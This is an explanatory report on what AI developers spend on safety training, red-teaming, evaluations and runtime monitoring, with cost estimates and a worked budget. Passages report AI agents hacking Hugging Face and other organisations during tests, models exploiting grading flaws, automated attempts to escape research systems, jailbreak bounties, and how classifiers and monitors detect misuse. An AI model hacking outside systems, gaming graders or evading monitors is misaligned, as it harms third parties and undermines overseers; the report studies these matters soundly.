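# How much AI companies should invest in safety validation, and how to measure it

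## What is safety validation, and what competes with it for resources?

Safety validation is the work that gives an AI model safety properties and gathers evidence that the model has them. A safety property is a claim about the model's behaviour, for example that it will refuse to help someone build a weapon, or that it will not take actions its user never authorised. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also do capability work, which is the research and training that make models able to do more. The two kinds of work compete for skilled people, large numbers of specialised chips, and time before a product goes on sale.

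A developer therefore has to decide how much to spend on safety validation. Anyone judging that decision, such as a regulator, an investor or the company's own board, needs a way to measure both the spending and what it achieved. How much to spend is hard to separate from how to measure it, because a company that counts loosely related work as validation can report a large effort while testing very little.

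### How developers train a model to behave safely

A language model begins as a network that learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. During this stage, called pre-training, it learns grammar, facts and programming, as well as how people write scams and bad medical advice. This training does not favour helpful answers over harmful ones. Developers then train the model further, and the part of this later training meant to make it behave safely is called safety training.

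The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually starts with a model already trained on example answers that people wrote. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a paid worker picks the better one. Developers collect comparisons instead of scores because people agree more easily on which of two answers is better than on what score each deserves.

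Next, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the workers' choices. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The usual assumption, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons and goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

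Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The next step is the reinforcement learning itself, in which the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so they maximise roughly the average reward minus β times the distance moved, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model only approximates what people want, so without the penalty, training tends to drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates and no person would pick.

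A single RLHF training run can make a model both safer and more useful, because the workers who rate its answers prefer ones that are helpful as well as harmless. Work that advances safety and capability at once is called dual-use, and it makes safety budgets hard to draw up.

Constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces much of the human labelling with a model's judgements under written principles (the "constitution"). In the original version, the model first answers provocative requests. It then critiques each answer against one of the principles and revises it, and developers train the model on the revisions. The next stage works much like RLHF, except that a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. People still write the principles and check the results, but the labelling takes mostly computing power.

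### How testers look for unsafe behaviour

Safety testing looks for faults in a model without changing it. In red-teaming, the adversarial form of safety testing, people or programs try to make the model behave unsafely so that the developer finds the faults before others do. A human red-teamer might spend days presenting a forbidden request as fiction or spreading it over a long conversation. An automated system generates thousands of attacks, runs them against the model and uses another model to grade the replies. Both methods produce a list of failures, often with the percentage of attempts that succeeded in causing them.

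Capability evaluations instead measure what a model could do if someone wanted it to cause harm. Testers might ask it to break into a purpose-built computer network, or to solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. They often supply tools and allow many attempts, and may use a version of the model that lacks the usual refusals, because they want to know the upper limit of its ability. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. This complicates budgeting, because a cheap, hurried evaluation can give a capable model the same low score as a model that lacks the ability.

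### Why training and testing need separate lines in a budget

Fitting brakes to a car and checking that the car stops are both safety work, but buying the brakes doesn't show that they work. With AI models, the two kinds of work are easier to confuse because the same team may do both and a company can report both as "safety".

Suppose a developer announces that it devotes 10% of its research compute (computing power used for research and development rather than for serving customers) to safety. If nine of those ten percentage points go to RLHF on the next product and one goes to tests, the developer uses only 1% of its research compute to find out whether the training worked. Some of the RLHF would have happened anyway, since it makes the product better. Readers could learn almost nothing from the 10% figure about how thoroughly anyone had looked for faults, even if the figure were entirely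 accurate.

Safety training needs separate tests to show whether it worked. A high score from the reward model is weak evidence of safety, because the model was trained to achieve it. Developers sensibly train the model to resist successful red-team attacks, but those attacks then lose most of their value as tests, so someone has to invent new ones. Testing alone doesn't make the model safer, because it finds faults without fixing them.

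### Staff, compute and calendar time

Safety validation uses staff, compute and calendar time, and money buys them at very different rates. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in a year, to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A company can hire safety researchers and still give them little compute, so the share of its staff who work on safety does not show what share of its compute goes to safety.

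Calendar time is the hardest resource to buy. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock-market listing warns that a training run may take weeks or months and may not succeed, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports. Testers can examine early versions during training, but they have to test the finished model between the end of training and the release date, when the company has a product ready to sell. A serious fault found then may require more training and another round of tests.

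Compute is the largest cost. The research organisation Epoch AI broke down spending at Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the three companies for which it had usable data. The percentages below are shares of each company's total expenses in the period, calculated from Epoch AI's dollar figures.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
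|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included under staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Chinese figures come from documents that both companies had to publish when they listed their shares. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because they rest on press reports of the company's projections late in the year, and Epoch AI inferred the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40%. OpenAI is missing because reports of its finances were less clear, although Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* adds that compute was probably its largest expense too.

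Anthropic's own filings have since shown a similar pattern. Compute and infrastructure made up about 55% of its operating expenses between January and September 2026 ($18.8 billion of $34.5 billion), according to figures in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

### Three uses for the same chips

A developer can use its chips for capability work, safety work or serving customers. Anthropic's filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that up to 7% more went to free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. OpenAI split its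 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Neither breakdown separates safety work from capability work. Most safety training and testing presumably counts as research compute, but some safety work counts as serving compute, such as running the programs that screen requests and answers while customers use a model. The extra compute these programs need is called the monitoring overhead.

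Chips used for safety validation could otherwise serve paying customers, since Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has. Based on totals in Tom's Hardware, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving paying customers. That ratio is an average, before partner fees and marketing, and is a poor guide to what one more chip would earn, but it gives some idea of what a manager gives up by reserving chips for a month of red-teaming. More chips are sometimes available at short notice, but they are expensive. CNN Chile attributes much of Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 to $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs considerably more than capacity under its long contracts.

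Research compute covers more than training the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released.

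For the Chinese companies, they took total spending from the listing documents. They then estimated the number of calculations behind each released model, divided it by the chips' actual speed, and multiplied the resulting GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. Every step adds uncertainty. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of that company's estimated training total, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The write-up also gives two different ranges for how efficiently chips run during reinforcement learning. The exact percentages aren't very reliable, but final runs would remain a minority of spending at all three companies even if the estimates were off by a factor of two.

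Denain and Wu count a released model's later training as part of its final run, so the RLHF that shapes the product falls within that run's small share of research compute. Trial runs and safety experiments compete with capability experiments for the rest. The choice of total also affects how large a safety budget looks, because a given sum would be between four and ten times as large a percentage of final training runs as of research compute.

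A company's safety share, meaning safety work as a percentage of a stated total, also depends on which total is used. If Anthropic had spent $410 million of compute on safety in 2025 (an invented number), its safety share would have been 10% of research compute, 6% of all compute or 4% of total expenses. There is also no settled definition of "all compute". Anthropic pays for the chips on which cloud companies run Claude for their own customers, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Whether these chips are counted could change estimates of the two companies' compute by 10 to 25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). For Google DeepMind, which uses its parent company's chips, Epoch AI could only narrow the total at the end of 2025 to the equivalent of between about 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

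### Input, process and outcome measures

Spending is only one thing an observer could measure. Input measures record the resources a company puts in, such as GPU-hours, salaries or weeks of delay. Process measures record what its people did with them, and outcome measures record how safe the system turned out to be.

If a company assigns twenty people to attack a new model for six weeks, the input is 120 person-weeks. Process measures would include whether the team attacked the version that customers received or an earlier one, and whether anybody fixed the problems it found. The outcome might be the proportion of new attacks that succeed after the fixes, or the number of harmful incidents in the year after release.

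Inputs are the easiest to count and to compare with a budget, but measuring them rewards spending, so a team that finds the same faults in half the time scores half as well. Process measures can expose work that exists mainly on paper, but a company can follow every step of a procedure that misses the important faults. Outcomes are closest to what people care about, but they are least available for the worst harms. Severe failures should be rare, so a safe system would be expected to go a year without one, but an unsafe system often would too, by luck.

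## What does each kind of safety work cost?

The cost of safety training is measured in GPU-hours, red-teaming in hours of people's time, testing before release in weeks of delay, and safeguards that run while customers use a model in a percentage of serving compute. Most published figures come from the developers themselves and cover a single component, so anyone estimating a whole budget has to combine figures and fill the gaps with assumptions.

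### Training from human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives some of the clearest figures. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which mostly just continued a text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The paper measures compute in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs a million billion calculations per second for a day. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the same-sized InstructGPT on example answers took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning run took 60. Together, the two took 1.8% as much compute as pre-training.

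Assuming a recent chip sustains 0.4 petaflop/s, the reinforcement learning run would take 3,600 GPU-hours, or about $9,000 at $2.50 per hour. That excludes failed and experimental runs, although Ouyang and colleagues say that the compute for all their runs and the data collection still cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-3.

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors for the labelling. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 prompts for which a worker ranked four to nine answers. Ranking is much cheaper than collecting each comparison separately, because ranking K answers yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. To save money, OpenAI had only one worker label most comparisons, even though any two workers agreed only about 73% of the time. Having three workers label each one would have roughly tripled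 the cost of labelling comparisons.

Little of this was strictly safety work. During training, the workers put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and the finished models usually followed harmful instructions. The training mainly made the models more useful. Workers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

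Reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger undertaking. In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its "largest planned frontier RL run", a project in its own right, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In such runs, developers reward models largely for completing tasks that involve writing code and using tools. This makes the models more capable whether or not it makes them safer, so most of the growth in reinforcement learning since InstructGPT should be counted as capability work.

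Some safety training happens in the same runs as other training. OpenAI says that it trains models to be honest about their actions and discourages them from exploiting flaws in the grading. A developer could estimate the cost of this by counting the tasks that exist only to teach safe behaviour. But if it changes the reward for every task to stop rewarding cheating, the change needs little extra compute, and any figure for its cost depends on how the developer chooses to divide up the cost of the run.

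### Constitutional training

*Constitutional AI* (2022) reports training a model to be harmless without any human labels for harmlessness. The researchers still used human labels for helpfulness, so the method removed only the cost of human safety labels.

When a model produces the critiques, revisions and comparisons, the developer pays for the compute. Suppose a comparison uses 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and the model costs $5 per million tokens to run. Each comparison then costs one cent. A worker who earns $20 per hour and spends three minutes on a comparison costs one dollar. At these rates, 100,000 comparisons cost $1,000 with the model and $100,000 with workers.

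These prices are invented, and specialists would cost far more than $20 per hour, but either sum is small compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. The time saved probably matters more, because after changing a principle, a developer can generate new labels without briefing a team of workers and waiting for them to finish.

### Red-teaming

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for the red-teaming of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly all the forbidden questions, but nobody found one. Anthropic's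 own summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 183 active participants over two months.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). If a developer paid professionals $150 per hour for the same work (another assumption), it would spend about $710,000, or between $490,000 and $1.1 million across that interval.

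Contests are much cheaper. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes to the four who got past all eight, or about $15 per hour of attack. Counting everyone who tried the demonstration, the total was more than 10,000 hours, at under $5.50 per hour. These rates are low because nearly all the contestants worked for nothing, and they exclude the cost of the staff who ran the contest and the compute behind more than 800,000 chats. A developer that needs fifty hours of a virologist's time in a particular week can't expect to get them from a contest.

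Serious faults become more expensive to find as a system improves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested several versions of the classifiers and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that drew harmful detail on more than five of eight target questions. Testing found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older version, or one per 53,000, but only one in about 198,000 queries to the new production version. Testing the new version took an estimated 1,736 hours, so at $150 per hour that finding would have cost about $260,000. Measuring a red team by faults found per dollar would therefore make its work look worse as the system improved.

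Some of the cost of safety work doesn't appear in a developer's accounts. Cunningham and colleagues thank two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for red-teaming various versions of the system. When public institutes use their own staff for this, taxpayers pay part of the cost of validating a commercial product.

Developers also automate red-teaming, which moves the cost from people to compute. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from its research systems. This is an ongoing expense, unlike a bounty programme that ends after two months.

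### Evaluations and the time they take

The computing cost of an automated evaluation is the number of tasks, times the number of attempts at each, times the cost of one attempt. In one test of its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent, and compared the results with those of an earlier model. Assuming an average cost of $2 per attempt, running each task once with both models would cost about $216,000. Long programming tasks can cost far more than $2 per attempt.

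Developers also have to keep replacing their tests. OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score on a public hacking benchmark might partly reflect material it had seen in training, so it built a new benchmark from 20 more recent software flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI also has to make its tests more realistic as its models improve, because a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be recognizably artificial to the next, according to its *How we measure alignment*. The computing cost of running a fixed test may fall as chips get cheaper, but the staff cost of building useful tests probably won't.

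The time companies allow for safety work has been more controversial than the money they spend on it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months for earlier ones.

OpenAI has since accepted some long delays. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and restarted its largest run only on 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the model's safeguards. In November, OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage of development, and that the company's new requirements slow releases.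 It gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

These delays suggest that OpenAI now gives up more time for safety than the 2025 report described. However, much of the summer's delay went into securing the research systems and expanding monitoring rather than giving testers longer with a finished model. A compulsory review also doesn't guarantee testers a set number of days.

Outside experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute just to investigate the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That excludes the engineering work on new controls and the cost of the pause. The pause cost less than the value of two weeks of all OpenAI's research compute, because other research and smaller training runs continued.

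### Safeguards that run while a model is in use

Safety training and testing cost roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million, but the cost of a safeguard that checks each conversation grows with use. Sharma and colleagues found that the first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. At that rate, a company that spent $100 million on running its model would have needed another $23.7 million.

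They also raised the model's refusal rate on real customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. Anthropic notes that the difference was not statistically significant, so the true increase could have been close to zero or well above 0.38 points.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the next version cut the extra compute to roughly 1% on traffic for Claude Opus 4.0, one of the company's larger models. Most of the reduction came from reusing calculations that the model makes anyway. A simple detector, called a linear probe, reads the model's internal activity as it writes and sends only suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier that uses more compute. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small screening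 model. In a month-long trial, the probe sent only about 5.5% of real traffic to the second classifier.

The 1% figure wouldn't hold for every model. The same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of a small, cheap model than to the cost of a large one.

The improvement in wrongful refusals is harder to judge. In the trial, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also list a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their baseline, the previous-generation system. Compared with that, the drop is only about a third. The 0.05% also includes any queries that deserved a refusal, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05%. On a service with 10 million queries a day, that would be at most 5,000 wrongful refusals daily.

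OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models has a far higher overhead. In August 2026, OpenAI put it at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model rather than training it, and said the figure varied a lot between workloads. The system also starts with detectors that read the model's internal activity and need little compute, but it then passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the full sequence of events. Checking several hours of an agent's activity for a breakout from its permitted environment takes more work than checking a chat for weapon instructions.

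The 20% overhead applies only to the compute the system monitors. At the time, this meant reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, plus all use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute this was. If monitored inference made up a quarter of its research compute, the overhead would equal 5% of research compute.

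A company spokesperson said the figure reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, so the August percentage may be a poor estimate of the whole system's current cost.

Monitoring also needs people on call. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

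### The alignment tax

Making a model safer can also make it slower or less capable, a loss that doesn't appear as spending. The alignment tax is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer. Ouyang and colleagues observed this tax when reinforcement learning made their models worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. They removed much of the loss by mixing some of the original pre-training into the new training. The models then did better than GPT-3 on one of the affected tests but still did worse on others.

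OpenAI worried about the tax because customers might choose a capable but unsafe model over a safer one that performed worse. But its customers got a better product overall. Workers who compared answers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The tax appeared on the reading tests but not in how well the model did what customers wanted.

The burden of newer safeguards is more often extra compute, delays and interrupted work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive cybersecurity, and that it expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately intended.

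### One-off and recurring costs

Building a system to train classifiers, or moving research onto isolated computers, is mostly a one-off cost. Red-teaming and evaluations recur with each release, and monitoring recurs with each use. A year's cost is therefore roughly

F + nR + hS

where F is the one-off work, n the number of releases, R the cost of validating each, S the compute that the safeguards cover, and h their overhead as a fraction of that compute.

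For a company with many customers, a small reduction in h can justify a lot of one-off research. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most about $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026. If its classifiers had screened all of that traffic, an overhead of 1% instead of 23.7% would have saved up to $550 million. The paper on the cheaper classifiers has 29 authors. If all of them had worked on nothing else for a year, at $520,000 each, their time would have cost about $15 million.

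### A worked budget for one release

The budget below is for a hypothetical developer that releases one model and serves it for a year. The final training run costs $100 million (40 million GPU-hours at $2.50 each), and serving the model costs $500 million in compute. An employee costs $10,000 per week, including overhead.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels for safety training | 50,000 comparisons at $5 | $0.25 million |
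| Compute for safety training | 2% of the cost of the final training run | $2 million |
| Safety training staff | 20 people for 12 weeks | $2.4 million |
| Outside red-teamers | 2,000 hours at $150 | $0.3 million |
| Automated evaluations | 500,000 attempts at $2 | $1 million |
| Safety testing staff | 30 people for 8 weeks | $2.4 million |
| Monitoring during training | 20% of $20 million of monitored inference | $4 million |
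| Classifiers in use | 1% of serving compute | $5 million |
| Staff to handle alerts | 10 people for a year | $5.2 million |
| **Total** | | **$22.55 million** |

The 2% for safety training is InstructGPT's ratio of later training to pre-training, used for lack of a better figure. The red-teaming hours are slightly above those for the 2026 classifiers. The two overheads are Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20%. The remaining quantities and prices are guesses. The budget leaves out one-off work such as building the classifiers.

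Safety testing costs $3.7 million, which is 16% of the total and equivalent to 3.7% of the cost of the final training run. This is less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on compute to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Little of the testing cost depends on the size of the model, so a smaller developer with a $5 million training run might have to spend the equivalent of 74% of that run's cost on testing.

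The total depends most on which safeguards the developer uses. The 2025 classifiers, with their 23.7% overhead, would raise the cost of classifiers from $5 million to $118.5 million, and the total to about $136 million. If the developer instead kept the cheaper classifiers and added monitoring with a 20% overhead to a quarter of its serving compute, it would pay another $25 million.

The table also leaves out the cost of delay. Suppose testing delays the finished model by four weeks, and the model would have earned $5 million more per week than the one it replaces, after serving costs. The developer then gives up $20 million, nearly as much as everything in the table combined. Doubling the outside red-teamers' hours would cost only $300,000 if they could all work at the same time, but giving the testing staff another four weeks would cost $1.2 million in salaries and another $20 million in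 lost income.

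## How much do AI companies devote to safety now?

Companies seldom publish budgets like the one above. Their disclosures about safety work are mostly one week's measurement at Anthropic, a pledge and a later remark from OpenAI, and announcements about staff and delays at both companies. Outsiders have tried to fill the gaps by counting employees and research papers.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. It disclosed this in September, along with measures of how much of its research its model Claude now does. Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, refers to. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, describes it as the share of the research done by AI that was devoted to safety.

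If Reuters is right, the two percentages limit how much of the research compute AI's own work could have used. Call that fraction w, and let x be the safety share of the remaining research. Then

6% = w × 12% + (1 − w) × x

Allowing for rounding, w can't be much above one half, because x can't be below zero. If w was a quarter, x was 4%. A quarter is a plausible guess, since Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, although that percentage measures work, not compute. If AI's part then grew to half and neither safety share changed, the overall figure would rise from 6% to 8% without anyone deciding to give safety a higher priority.

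Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If, hypothetically, 10% of its research compute had served both aims equally, counting that compute as safety work would have raised the safety share from 6% to 16%.

The company also cautions that safety research often needs less compute than other research. Reading a model's conversations or studying the internals of a small network uses few chips, whereas a trial training run can use thousands. If each safety researcher used a third as much compute as a capability researcher, a 6% share of compute would correspond to about 16% of the researchers.

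One week is a short sample for something as uneven as research compute. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of research compute and a large training run uses 30. When the run ends and its chips go to serving customers, research compute falls to 70 units, and the safety share rises from 6% to 8.6% although safety work has stayed the same. A pause in training could have the same effect. An average over several months would be harder to distort, by accident or by choosing a favourable week.

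The 6% mostly reflects Anthropic's effort before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AIs had hacked other organisations, and the share may have risen since. The sample week ended a day before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. Its staff had discovered this by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

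Tom's Hardware estimated that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and internal use, which would be about $227 million per week in the first half of 2026. If July was similar, the 6% of research compute used for safety would be about $14 million per week, or 4% of all the company's compute. Two weeks at that rate would cost more than the hypothetical budget for one release. This conversion is rough because Anthropic's research total may cover different work from the Tom's Hardware estimate. The company's safety work includes research on future risks as well as validation of the next product.

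Some of Anthropic's safeguards may also fall outside the 6%. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and the company screened every action before an agent carried it out. The screening made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000. Reuters did not report whether the compute for this screening counted as safety work. Including it could change the percentage noticeably, since OpenAI's monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored.

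### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, another researcher, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

OpenAI's pledge could mean very different amounts of compute. If OpenAI had secured 100 chips, a generous reading would give the team 20 of them for the full four years. A stricter reading would give it a fifth of one year's computing from those chips, spread over four years, equivalent to 5 chips throughout. Both readings tie the pledge to the compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), the generous version would have amounted to 6.7% of its compute after one year and 2.2% after two.

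OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024) that May. They said the company turned down the team's requests for compute, that research vice president Bob McGrew relayed the refusals, and that chief technology officer Mira Murati took part in the decisions. Neither executive responded to Fortune's requests for comment. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

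Fortune relied on unnamed sources for the refusals, but Leike's public statements are consistent with its account. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. Outsiders can't tell how far short of the pledge OpenAI fell without a count of the GPU-hours the team received, and even with that count, the pledge's unclear wording would make the shortfall hard to calculate.

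The number of people working on long-term risks fell as well. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he presumably learned of later departures secondhand. His count also excludes other safety staff, such as those who trained ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests or red-teamed new models, and their number could have grown over the same months.

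### OpenAI's compute in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's research chief told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10% of the company's compute had moved to safety work. That figure covers only the compute that moved, so safety work's total share also includes whatever it used before. If it already used 3% (an invented number), it would now use 8 to 13%.

The size of the shift also depends on whether the percentage refers to all of OpenAI's compute or only its research compute. If OpenAI still used about half of its compute for research, as in 2025, 5 to 10% of all its compute would equal 10 to 20% of its research compute. If the percentage refers to research compute, the shift would be 2.5 to 5% of the total. The statement therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI devotes a larger share to safety than Anthropic does, especially since the two companies may classify work differently. Monitoring alone,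 with its high overhead, could account for much of the shift.

The shift could still involve more compute than the 2023 pledge did, even though the percentage is smaller. OpenAI's compute has very likely more than quadrupled since July 2023, and if so, 5% of the present total is larger than 20% of the old one.

When OpenAI restricted a model for safety reasons in August, most of the freed chips appear to have gone to other models. On 7 August, the company had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the most serious level in its safety rules, and moved the model to more secure computers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that over the next week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the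 decline.

These percentages are enough to work out how little the total changed. Let A be Astra's original allocation and B the allocation to all other models. The increase elsewhere made up 85% of Astra's loss, so

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

This gives B ≈ 2.9 × A, so Astra-class models started with about a quarter of the chips in the analysis. The chips that nobody reassigned were 15% of Astra's loss, or only about 2% of the total.

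OpenAI concludes that compute stays valuable under new controls because it can move to other uses. The Next Web adds that the figures also measure how much a safety restriction achieved at a company that wanted it to work. Estimates of safety effort can't assume that all the compute freed by restricting one model goes to safety. Some of the chips may have gone to safety work, since The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI was running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. Others may have gone to capability work on less restricted models, and the figures don't separate the two.

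They also complicate OpenAI's claim, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The company slowed work on its most advanced models, but in the week after the restrictions on Astra, it used its chips for other models at nearly the rate it had used them before.

OpenAI gave up sales when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. KTVU reports that the company's own researchers had raised safety concerns and that OpenAI said it needed to balance the new model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already spent the compute for training, mostly on capability work, so holding the model back did not increase the company's safety share. But the lost sales could far exceed the cost of the tests. A measure based only on safety spending would leave out this loss, even though the loss is strong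 evidence that test results influenced a decision.

### Anthropic's staff moves and training delay

Anthropic had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and the economic effects of AI in November 2025, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. The company had about 2,000 employees around that time, judging by its later growth, so the teams would have made up 15% of its staff if they averaged five people each, or 30% if they averaged ten. Even if the team sizes were known, this count would overstate safety validation, because researchers who study the effect of AI on jobs don't test whether a model is safe.

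Anthropic's later staff moves are easier to interpret because the company said how many people it was moving and where most of the first group came from. By late November 2026, it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pre-training and running models. At that point, it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. OpenAI also reassigned engineers to safety work that autumn.

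One hundred people are just under 2% of the 5,300 Anthropic employed at the end of September. They probably matter more than that percentage suggests, because the total includes salespeople, lawyers and other staff who don't build models. Moving people from capability teams to safety also changes the ratio between the two more than hiring does, because it shrinks one group while growing the other. At a hypothetical company with 1,000 people on capability and 200 on safety, moving 130 would reduce the ratio from 5:1 to about 2.6:1, while hiring 130 more safety staff would reduce it only to about 3:1.

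However, much of the new work is on security. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and begun replacing outside software with its own. This work protects the models from thieves but provides little evidence about how they behave. Other projects are closer to safety validation. Anthropic is changing its training data and reinforcement learning tasks to improve the model's alignment, and before using significant new algorithms in training, it checks whether they are safe and can be monitored. Mathur doesn't say how the staff are divided among these projects.

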